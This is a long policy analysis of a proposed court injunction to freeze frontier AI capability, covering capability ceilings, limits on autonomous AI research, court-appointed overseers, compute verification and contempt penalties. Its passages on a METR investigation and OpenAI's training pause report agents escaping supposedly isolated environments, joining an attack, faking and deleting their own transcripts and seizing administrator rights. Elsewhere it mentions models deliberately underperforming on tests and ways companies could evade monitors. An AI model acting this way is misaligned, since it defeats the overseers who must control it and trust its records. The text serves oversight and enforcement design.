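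The order would be easy to apply to public releases, with one exception. Google sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. If each company has its own ceiling, Google could break the order by offering its customers the stronger Claude Fable 5.2. The judge could avoid this by limiting the freeze to systems that a company developed itself. Google's own latest release would probably have been allowed under the order. Gemini 4 Neon, the last in a run of four models, was released on 18 November, six days after the filing. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as mid-tier, which suggests that it is weaker than Google's best.

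### Knowing before training ends

The simplest rule a company could check before starting a training run would be a limit on the run's compute. Compute is a poor guide to capability, and such a limit is easy to get around. A company could divide one large run into several small ones, each starting from the last one's final parameters. It could also train a small model on answers written by a large one, a method called distillation, which passes on much of the large model's ability using a fraction of the compute. To prevent this, the limit would have to count the compute used in every earlier run from which a model descends and in producing its training data.

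Developers can also forecast the result. As training compute C grows, a model's average error in predicting text, called the loss L, falls along a smooth curve:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here L₀ is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and developers estimate the constants a and b from small runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. An order could require such a forecast before each large run and forbid the run if the model was forecast to be more capable than the baseline.

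However, the loss is only loosely related to what a model can do, and OpenAI found some abilities much harder to predict. Suppose the baseline is 174 on Epoch AI's index and the error in a company's forecasts of a model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points. A run with a forecast of 172 would have a 25% chance of ending above the baseline. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would have to aim for 169, well below the score of the model it already sells.

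Tests during training depend less on prediction. The developer saves a copy of the parameters at set points, gives each copy a short, standard course of post-training so that it can take the tests, and compares it with the baseline model. The spacing of the tests determines how far a model can exceed the baseline before the next test. If ability rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, a model that goes from 90% to 100% of the baseline model's compute gains 10 × log₁₀(1/0.9), or about half a point. Testing at every tenth of the baseline's compute would therefore keep any overshoot well within the margin of error that the comparison needs. Post-training would need more frequent tests, since it can add much more ability for the same compute.

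Testing this early would change the companies' routine. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) from xAI, now part of SpaceX, reports safety tests only on a near-final version of the model. But the White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September already asks companies to track risks during training, as EconoTimes notes.

A forecast and tests would work best together. A company could start a large run if it honestly forecast that the resulting model would be no more capable than the baseline, and it would have to stop if a test showed otherwise. A company could then comply with a ban on what the order calls "develop", because it would breach the order only by starting a run it expected to exceed the baseline or by continuing one after a failed test.

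### Hard cases

The order would not affect a patch that closes a hole in the sealed environment where agents run, because such a patch adds nothing to a model's ability. Patches to the model itself are harder to classify. A developer may retrain an agent to ignore hostile instructions hidden in a web page, and an agent that isn't misled will finish more of its tasks and score higher. Security training can also improve a model more broadly. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* reports that Google built the general and restricted cybersecurity versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash on one base model, and that Google credits cybersecurity training for part of the gains in coding and reasoning.

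Safety training also makes models more useful. OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) used people's ratings of answers to train versions of GPT-3 to do what users intended. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. An exemption for safety training would therefore allow much ordinary progress, and companies could describe most post-training as safety work. It would be wiser to hold safety training to the same ceiling and let a company ask the judge for permission when a particular fix would exceed it.

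The order would allow cheaper models of equal ability, but it would interfere with the usual way of making them. Developers often distil a small model from a larger, stronger one they have just trained. They would instead have to distil from their November 2026 models, which could bring small models up to the baseline but would help little after that.

Specialised scientific systems are a problem mainly for Google. Its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any chatbot but is useless for almost everything else. An improved AlphaFold could violate an order that compared systems subject by subject, though it has little to do with agents that escape. SB 53 covers only foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for general use, and the judge could use that definition in the order. That would leave out specialised systems that help design viruses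 or toxins, which a judge worried about biological weapons might want to cover separately.

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, may eventually need stronger models than the order would allow. Some failures, such as deliberately doing badly on tests, appeared only once models were capable enough, and a fix that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. I don't think this justifies an exemption at the start of a freeze.

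Researchers would still have plenty to study, because the baseline models already cause problems that nobody knows how to prevent. Stronger models are also not always more helpful in this work. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. An exemption for building stronger models to test them would recreate the conditions in which the July attack began. If the freeze lasted for years, the case for allowing particular experiments under outside supervision would become much stronger.

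### How much of the research AI already does

The second clause, which would ban autonomous AI research, is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Recursive self-improvement is the first of the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny.

If the clause covered every use of AI in research, it would halt most of the companies' work. By September 2026, AI was the main author of 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that draws on Google's safety report. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed figures between 80% and 90%. But only 11.9% of DeepMind's changes were fully autonomous, which DeepMind defines as made with fewer than three rounds of instructions from people. In the other 88.1%, people had to steer or contribute, for example by setting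 the direction, correcting the AI repeatedly or rewriting important parts.

These figures are a weak guide to who directs the research. A code change can be anything from a corrected typo to a new training method, and an employee who writes none of the code may still have made every important decision.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end, and that people remain involved. Yet on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). According to the article, AI now helps researchers design networks, tune settings, generate training data and debug new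 models, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

Both statements could be true. AI can do most of one kind of work without making the whole project much faster, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 20% of the time needed to develop a new model and AI makes that part ten times faster, the project still takes 82% as long as before, because training runs and data centre construction go no faster. Google also had reason to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in a newspaper interview.

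### Where "autonomously" could begin

AI can take over research by degrees, and the clause has to draw a line somewhere among them.

| What the AI does | What people still decide | Under the second clause |
|---|---|---|
| Completes lines of code | The program and its design | Allowed |
| Writes and tests a whole change on request | What to change and whether to accept it | Allowed |
| Runs an experiment that a researcher has chosen | The question and the method | Probably allowed |
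| Chooses the next experiments toward a goal | The goal and the budget | Probably forbidden |
| Sets goals and divides computing power among projects | Little or nothing | Forbidden |

DeepMind's figures suggest that most of its AI-written code still belongs in the upper part of this table. But AI agents already control some of the computing resources for developing the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). This is ordinary administration if the agents only schedule jobs that people have chosen, but they are directing research if they decide which ideas get computing time.

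The clause makes sense only for larger decisions, because a ban on every automatic decision would go too far. As early as 2016, Zoph and Le at Google had a program propose thousands of network designs, train each one and use the results to choose what to try next. Developers also use AI models to grade vast numbers of answers during post-training, without a person deciding each grade.

DeepMind's threshold of three rounds of instructions is easy to check in a company's logs, but an employee could satisfy it by typing "continue" three times. Requiring human approval has a similar weakness. A team at Google Cloud found that developers who faced constant small approval requests began to click "Approve" by reflex. Even an employee who spends fifteen minutes on each proposed experiment can judge only about thirty in a working day, and a large group of agents could propose hundreds.

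The most workable order would let AI carry out experiments but require people to choose the large ones. A named employee would have to select every experiment above a set amount of compute and record its purpose before it starts. AI could then write the code, tune the settings and analyse the results. An employee would also have to approve any change to the method for training the next model. The compute threshold would need to be high enough that few experiments required approval. The order would also need to limit the total compute for smaller experiments, so that agents could not avoid the threshold by splitting up the same research.

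On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress to bar developers from using a newly trained breakthrough model in research on the next generation for 60 to 90 days, according to 凤凰网. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that the essay containing the proposal also describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. A waiting period is easier to apply than a test of autonomy, because the company only has to keep the model out of its research until a certain date. It would not satisfy the plaintiffs, since after three months the company could use the model for as much research as it liked. But it would be awkward for Anthropic to argue that no court could restrict the use of AI in AI research when its chief executive has asked Congress to do so.

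## How a court could monitor compliance and punish violations

Most violations of the requested order would happen out of sight, inside a company's own data centres and code. OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026 is a good test of how much outsiders can see, because the company said it had stopped roughly the work the order would forbid.

### What outsiders could confirm about OpenAI's pause

Condon reports that when OpenAI announced its September pause, it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. On 28 September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

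The pause lasted about four weeks. On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, and the models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 25 days after that announcement.

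Reuters' story about the nonprofits' lawsuit, republished by Claims Journal, did not mention that training had resumed, so the release seemed to break OpenAI's promise, although by OpenAI's account it did not.

Outsiders could confirm the dates of these statements and that GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on sale, but not that any training run had stopped. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's first pause, after the July attack, covered only "some aspects" of training. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, the trial-and-error part of post-training, were still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. If the September pause worked the same way, OpenAI could have trained much of GPT-6.2 Astra during it without saying anything false. The public facts are equally consistent with training during the pause, before it, or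 in the 25 days after it.

Someone with access to OpenAI's ordinary records could probably tell within a few days what the company had paused. A scheduling log lists which jobs ran on which chips, and the saved copies of a model's parameters carry dates. Watching the data centres from outside would not be enough, because chips that stop training can serve customers instead and use about as much power.

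### People a judge can appoint

A California judge has no engineers on staff, but section 730 of the Evidence Code lets the judge appoint an expert to investigate a question, write a report and testify. The judge divides the cost between the parties, and either side can cross-examine the expert. The section applies before and during a trial, so it is better suited to a dispute about one model's capabilities than to years of supervision.

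A referee is closer to a deputy judge. Under section 638 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a referee can decide an issue if both sides agree, and the decision then stands as the court's own. The companies would be unlikely to agree to this. Section 639 allows a judge to appoint a referee without agreement, but only for certain jobs, such as disputes over documents or an accounting needed to carry out a judgment, and the judge must then consider the referee's findings independently.

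The best basis for a permanent overseer is the Unfair Competition Law. Section 17203 allows a court to make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice, "including the appointment of a receiver". A receiver takes control of property on the court's behalf. In 2006 a federal judge, Thelton Henderson, put a receiver in charge of all medical care in California's prisons after the state had failed for years to make improvements it had promised. A judge is unlikely to hand all of Google to a receiver, but could give one custody of a single forbidden model, so that the company could neither sell it nor keep using it internally.

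Sworn reports are the cheapest tool. Every three months, a named executive at each company could list its large training runs and its most capable models in use, under penalty of perjury. The signer would have a personal reason to check the facts, but the report could still be wrong if colleagues gave the signer wrong information.

### Earlier overseers

The closest precedent is the technical committee in *United States v. Microsoft*, the antitrust case over the Windows monopoly. The 2002 judgment set up a committee of three software experts. The government plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and had to let it study source code, inspect records and interview employees. The committee's engineers spent years checking whether the technical documents Microsoft had to provide to competitors were complete. They found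 so many faults that the court extended the judgment, which was due to end in 2007, until 2011.

However, the judgment barred the committee's findings from being used as evidence and its members from testifying. This may have made Microsoft's employees more open with the committee. A similar rule would be a mistake in an AI case, where the overseer might be the only person outside the company who had seen the evidence of a breach.

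Judge Amit Mehta ordered a similar committee for Google in 2025, in the antitrust case over its search engine. Google must share some search data with competitors, and the committee helps the plaintiffs implement and enforce the judgment, including the safeguards for that data. Its members must be experts in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence and data security, and cannot have worked recently for Google or its competitors. The same rule would exclude many of the best candidates here, because the five defendants employ a large share of the people who know how to train a frontier model. A judge would have to draw on universities, testing organisations and people who had left the industry.

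Several of the companies have already promised to accept milder outside checks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is a voluntary agreement by six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is part of a policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which the vice president praised at its launch (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

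Under the accord, EconoTimes notes, the companies commission the checks themselves. The plaintiffs object to this arrangement, arguing in their complaint, quoted by Claims Journal, that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products." The auditors look for risks, whereas an overseer would have to determine whether a model had passed a ceiling. Still, a company that has already given auditors a room and a set of logs would find it hard to convince a judge that outside access is impossible.

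### What an overseer would have to see

If the judge set a ceiling by direct comparison with the best model each company had finished by 12 November 2026, and required people to choose the larger experiments, the overseer would need access to five sets of records.

| What the overseer checks | Access needed | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline model | Its saved parameters | Replace it with a stronger one |
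| Training runs | Scheduling logs and dated copies of the parameters | Rent chips that are not in the logs |
| Test results | Both models, with filters removed | Train the new model to do badly |
| Internal deployment | Records of which models employees and agents use | List a new model under an old name |
| AI-directed research | Approvals of experiments and a sample of agents' transcripts | Approve everything without reading it |

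The court would first need to protect the baseline, because the dispute may last for years. A company can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the file that holds a model's parameters. Changing even one parameter produces a different fingerprint. If each company gave the court the fingerprint of its best model now, it could not later substitute a stronger one to raise the baseline. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model. OpenAI would also have to keep GPT-6.1 Astra, at least until a judge had decided whether unreleased models count towards the baseline.

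To check the test results, the overseer should run the comparison itself rather than rely on the company's report. It would also have to keep the test tasks secret, because a company could otherwise train the saved model on them and raise the capability limit it is held to.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can do, has already tried something like this. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work in its offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account so far of what outsiders can learn inside a frontier company.

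They read messages that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had posted on a shared board, and traced how about 700 of them came to join the attack. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. An overseer with similar access could have established what OpenAI's September pause covered.

The terms were far narrower than a court would need, though. OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI used a simpler and broader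 search that produced 1,196 transcripts, and METR then substantially expanded and revised its report. An overseer who depends on the company's searches may not find out what they missed.

METR also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Comparing two models would be impossible under those conditions. OpenAI was allowed to remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions, but a court could not let the company under investigation decide what to remove.

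METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted the use of about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. A court-appointed overseer would not have this concern, because it would not depend on companies' invitations.

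METR itself thinks outside investigators should have more access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asks for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes. A judge could grant much of this in an injunction, including the right to enter a building, copy records and question staff.

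Two of METR's difficulties would remain even then. Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. A defence lawyer would use such mistakes to challenge the evidence in a contempt hearing. An overseer could use AI to find suspicious passages, but a person would have to check every passage that went into evidence.

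The other difficulty is that AI agents may falsify the records. In July, agents looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, and some managed to make one command appear in the record as another. METR found such fakes, all of them small experiments, in about 7% of the transcripts. By 19 July, according to a talk by OpenAI, agents had also gained administrator rights on the computers that held their message board. The logs could therefore be wrong even if every employee is honest, so the order should require the company to copy them immediately to storage that neither its agents nor its researchers can change.

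### Checking computing power

Researchers have worked on the same problem for treaties, in which one country would want proof that another was not secretly training a powerful model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide it into four checks:

1. The computing jobs that a developer declares are what it says they are.
2. The declared models have the properties that the rules require.
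3. The known data centres run no large undeclared jobs.
4. The developer has no hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The other three use equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They conclude that the methods based on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

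A San Francisco judge could monitor compliance more easily than a treaty inspector could. The defendants are five known companies in a country with working courts, and a judge can order their staff to testify. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and they often move between the companies. California already protects employees who report crimes to the authorities, and SB 53 adds protection for some AI safety staff. The order should extend these protections to anyone who talks to the overseer.

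Physical inspections could also start at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes them as the simple way to track AI chips, requiring only access to the data centre. A judge can order that access without the negotiation a treaty would require.

For the third check, the overseer adds up the chip time in the declared jobs and compares it with the time available. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs account for 95% of them, 3.6 million chip-hours are missing. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of a good 2023 chip, the chips could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in that time, a twentieth of SB 53's threshold of 10^26. A gap of this size could easily conceal some post-training, though not a large training run. Newer chips are several times faster, so the tolerated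 gap would have to be smaller.

The overseer could check a random sample of the declared work instead of every job. If a company spent 1% of its chip-hours on a forbidden run disguised as something else, and the overseer examined 300 chip-hours picked at random, there would be about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) that at least one came from that run. The company would have to finalize its records before learning which ones the overseer will check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes this kind of sampling, using data from network taps, in a system designed to keep business secrets and customer data with the company.

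Hidden data centres are the hardest part of enforcing a treaty, and Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable* calls the detection of hidden capacity the determining problem. They matter less for this injunction because an American company could hardly build a secret data centre large enough for frontier training while publishing accounts for its investors. Renting chips from another firm would be easier to hide, so the overseer should see the company's cloud contracts and invoices.

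The monitoring equipment is less ready than the people. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips or enforcing limits on them, and finds that engineers have hardly examined the ones that policy proposals rely on. A more elegant method would be a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A company might prove that a training run stayed under a limit without showing the overseer its code or data. Peigné (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argues that such proofs are possible for frontier training, but a judge supervising five companies next year could not rely on this method.

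All this research leans towards monitoring computing power because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. But the requested order would limit capability, which better algorithms and tools can raise without leaving any trace in records of chips, so only tests on the models themselves could show a breach. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they write that proving a model stayed below some number of operations does not prove that the number addresses the danger.

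### Protecting trade secrets

An overseer would see highly valuable trade secrets, including the parameters of unreleased models and the methods used to train them. California judges often handle trade secrets, and section 3426.5 of the Civil Code requires them to protect such secrets by reasonable means, such as closed hearings, sealed records and orders forbidding disclosure. To seal a record, a judge must find that the reason for secrecy outweighs the public's right to see the record, and must seal no more than necessary.

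The defendants in this case are, unusually, competitors. Lawyers normally send every filing to all the other parties, which here would give Anthropic's training plans to Google and Meta. Each company's reports should therefore go only to the judge, the overseer and a few of the plaintiffs' outside lawyers, who would promise not to share them. The public could get a short summary of whether each company had complied.

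Theft is a greater worry than disclosure in court. A thief needs only a copy of the parameters to run a model, so the overseer should test models on the company's premises and take away only the results. METR worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI let METR publish no more than thirty passages of raw reasoning. Such limits are reasonable if the judge sets them.

### Proving contempt

If the overseer found a breach, the plaintiffs could ask the judge to hold the company in contempt, which is disobedience of a court order. They would file a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge would order the company to appear and answer it. The plaintiffs would then have to prove four things:

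1. A valid order clearly forbade what the company did.
2. The company knew about the order.
3. It was able to obey.
4. It disobeyed wilfully.

California treats this kind of contempt almost as a crime, so the plaintiffs must prove each point beyond reasonable doubt.

The second and third points would rarely cause trouble, because the companies are parties to the case and can nearly always obey an order not to train a model. The first would reopen all the arguments about what "more capable" means. The fourth depends on what the company's decision-makers knew. Researchers might continue a run without telling anyone that it had failed a test, and the company could then say it never meant to disobey. The overseer should therefore report every failed test to a named executive the same day.

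The standard of proof creates another problem. If a comparison gives a 95% probability that a new model is better than the old one, there is still one chance in twenty that it isn't, which many judges would call a reasonable doubt. The order can avoid this problem by forbidding a company to *continue training after a failed test*. The plaintiffs would then have to prove only that the test produced a certain result and that training continued, both of which are in the logs, rather than how capable the model really was.

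Duties to report and to give access are even easier to enforce, because nobody needs to measure anything to see that a report is missing or that a guard turned the overseer away. The order should rely on these duties as much as possible.

A company accused of contempt would have to hand over its documents, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. An individual accused of contempt can refuse to testify.

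### What disobedience would cost

The fines for contempt are small. Section 1218 of the Code of Civil Procedure sets a maximum of $1,000 and five days in jail for each contempt. If the judge counted each day of forbidden training as a separate contempt, the fines for a full year could total $365,000. The judge can also make the company pay the plaintiffs' legal costs for the contempt proceedings.

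Section 17207 of the Unfair Competition Law adds a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction against unfair competition. Each day of continuing conduct is a separate violation, so a year would come to at most $2.19 million. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent that much roughly every 13 minutes on capital investments in 2025, which totaled about $91 billion. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $67,000 worth of OpenAI's models a day, eleven times the maximum daily penalty.

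Only the state attorney general, a district attorney or certain county and city lawyers can collect this penalty, so the four nonprofits could not. A public prosecutor would have to bring a separate civil action, which courts must give priority over most other civil cases. The judge can set the penalty at up to $6,000 for each violation, taking into account the harm, how long the conduct lasted, the company's wealth and anything it did to correct the problem.

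A prosecutor could try to increase the number of violations instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, under related sections of the state's consumer laws where the maximum is lower, at $2,500 per violation. The total was high because the trial judge had counted each misleading communication separately. If a judge counted each customer who received a forbidden AI system in the same way, a million customers would expose the company to $6 billion in penalties. The wording about daily violations gives the company a good argument against this, but releasing a forbidden model would still carry a serious financial risk. The penalties are weakest against a company that trains a forbidden model in secret and keeps it for internal use, because there would be no customers to count.

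Jail is the stronger threat. Under section 1219, a judge can jail a person who refuses to do something the order requires until they do it. An executive jailed for withholding training logs could secure release at any time by producing them. This works for duties to act, such as giving the overseer access or handing a model to a receiver, which is another reason to include such duties in the order. Wilful disobedience of a court order is also a misdemeanour in California, punishable by up to six months in jail, but only a public prosecutor can bring that charge.

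A contempt finding would also hurt a company's standing with investors and customers. In November Anthropic set terms for a share offering worth $64.35 billion, according to EconoTimes. A public company would have to tell its shareholders if it was defying a court over its main product, and its business customers would wonder whether a judge was about to order the withdrawal of the model they used.

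### What happened to Apple

*Epic v. Apple* shows how a rich technology company may respond to an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law. Epic Games, which makes the game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in federal court in 2020 over its App Store rules. In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but found that Apple had acted unfairly under that law by stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay. She ordered Apple to let developers link to outside payment pages.

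The injunction took effect in January 2024, after the appeals ended. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through them, compared with its usual 30%. Developers also had to pay someone else to process the payments, so a link usually saved them nothing. Apple also restricted how the links could look and showed customers a warning screen. By May, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

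In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. Internal documents had convinced her that Apple knew its commission would make the links useless and had invented a justification afterwards. She found that a vice-president had lied about this under oath, and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal charges against the company and the executive. She also forbade Apple to take any commission on purchases through the links. In December 2025 the federal appeals court upheld the finding of contempt but overturned the complete ban on commissions. The court reasoned that a judge can use civil contempt to force obedience or to compensate the other side, and that a permanent ban on any payment was closer to a punishment. It sent the case back for the judge to consider what Apple could fairly charge.

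The Apple case is somewhat encouraging for the four nonprofits, because a court held one of the world's largest companies to an order under the same California law even though the company had obeyed its literal words. AI companies could also follow an order's wording while evading its purpose, for example by describing a stronger model as a set of tools around an old one. But the contempt finding came 15 months after the injunction began, and Apple had published its new rules. A forbidden training run leaves no public trace and could be finished in about four months.

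Gonzalez Rogers also had stronger powers than a judge of the San Francisco Superior Court would have. In federal court, the party alleging civil contempt must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the judge can set daily fines high enough to make a rich company obey. Losing the commission could cost Apple far more than a penalty of $6,000 a day.

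A state judge would do better to require approval in advance than to rely on punishing violations afterward. The injunction could forbid each company to start a training run above a set size, or to deploy a new model, until the overseer had certified in writing that the conditions were met. A missing certificate is easy to prove beyond reasonable doubt. If a company went ahead anyway, the judge could order it to hand the model to a receiver and jail any executive who refused. The overseer would need enough staff to answer within days, because every delay would also stop lawful work.

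## Who would be bound, and what other developers could do

An injunction binds the defendants and anyone who knowingly helps them break it. Officers, employees and contractors must obey it in their work for a defendant. Other people may do what it forbids, even for the same reasons as the defendants. In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), a salesman left an employer that was under a patent injunction, set up his own business and infringed the same patent. Judge Learned Hand found no contempt, because a court cannot "enjoin the world at large." A California appeals court ruled similarly in *People v. Conrad* (1997), where an injunction against some anti-abortion protesters did not bind others who shared their aim but acted independently.

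A researcher could therefore leave OpenAI the day after the order and build a stronger model at a new company, as long as OpenAI had no part in it. OpenAI could sue over stolen trade secrets, but it could not enforce a non-compete clause, because California law voids such clauses.

### The companies the plaintiffs sued

The Platkin LLP complaint names Meta's parent company, Meta Platforms. It also names Google LLC, which runs Google's products, but not its parent, Alphabet, or the British company behind Google DeepMind. A parent does not have to obey an order just because it owns a defendant. But the British company could hardly claim to develop Gemini independently, since its researchers work in joint teams with colleagues in California and train models on Google's chips. If Alphabet moved the work to a new subsidiary, the judge would ask who had supplied the staff and computing power.

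The plaintiffs could remove the doubt by adding both companies as defendants, and they can amend the complaint once without permission before the defendants answer it. California plaintiffs often list "Does 1 through 100" as placeholders for defendants they identify later, but this complaint's caption lists only the seven names.

The plaintiffs were more careful with OpenAI, suing the OpenAI Foundation as well as the business. An order against the business alone might have let the Foundation do the same work through another company. They sued SpaceX's two AI subsidiaries but not SpaceX itself, which could matter if SpaceX or another subsidiary owns the data centres.

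An order can also bind a company that buys the business. The US Supreme Court held in *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973) that a company that buys a business knowing of its unlawful conduct may have to remedy it. AI companies often change structure, so the injunction should mention successors expressly.

Cloud providers are the outsiders whose help matters most. If Amazon knew about the order and still ran a forbidden training job for Anthropic, it could be in contempt. The plaintiffs should send each provider a copy of the order, because a court can punish outsiders only for knowingly helping to breach it. Amazon could still train its own models on neighboring chips, however capable those models became.

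Microsoft is a harder case. Under an October 2025 agreement, it has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and may pursue advanced AI on its own. If Microsoft trained one of those models further for its own products, without OpenAI's involvement, a judge would struggle to call that helping OpenAI.

### Work in other states and abroad

An injunction applies to a person rather than a place, so a judge with authority over a company can forbid it to do something anywhere in the world. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area, which gives a California court general authority over them. SpaceX is headquartered in Texas. Unless its AI companies are headquartered in California, the plaintiffs would have to show that their claims arise from what those companies do in the state, such as research in local offices or sales to residents.

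The Unfair Competition Law itself may not stretch as far as the judge's authority. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that it did not cover overtime that Oracle owed to non-residents for work in other states, even though Oracle had decided in California not to pay it. The companies could argue that training in a Texas data centre is likewise out of reach. The plaintiffs have a fair answer. Engineers in San Francisco write the code and start the run, and a model that escapes can harm Californians wherever its chips are. The argument is weaker for a model that people in London develop on computers outside the state. (The Constitution also limits a state's power over commerce elsewhere.)

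The court could enforce the injunction outside California only through people and property in the state. English courts, for example, enforce foreign judgments for money but traditionally not foreign injunctions. The San Francisco judge could instead forbid Google LLC to supply chips, code or money for prohibited work in London, and punish the company if it disobeyed. The judge would have no similar way to enforce the injunction against a developer in Beijing with no business in California.

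### Developers outside the order

The strongest developers outside the order are probably American and Chinese, though Mistral, in Paris, also builds large models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the best-known Chinese developers, and all three have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

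The nonprofits did not sue Amazon, Thinking Machines, Nvidia or Reflection AI. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026, although it had closed its artificial general intelligence lab in July. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, calls Ergo the best American open-weight model in a while and also discusses recent models from the other three companies.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Ergo was 175 days behind at release. Among earlier models, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

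Other estimates fall in the same range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months on Epoch AI's capability index and 4.4 months on METR's measure of task length. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but both figures use other organisations' data. All these estimates leave out the frontier companies' unreleased models, so the true lag is longer. They also depend on benchmarks, which may overstate the abilities of models trained to do well on them.

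### China's shortage of chips

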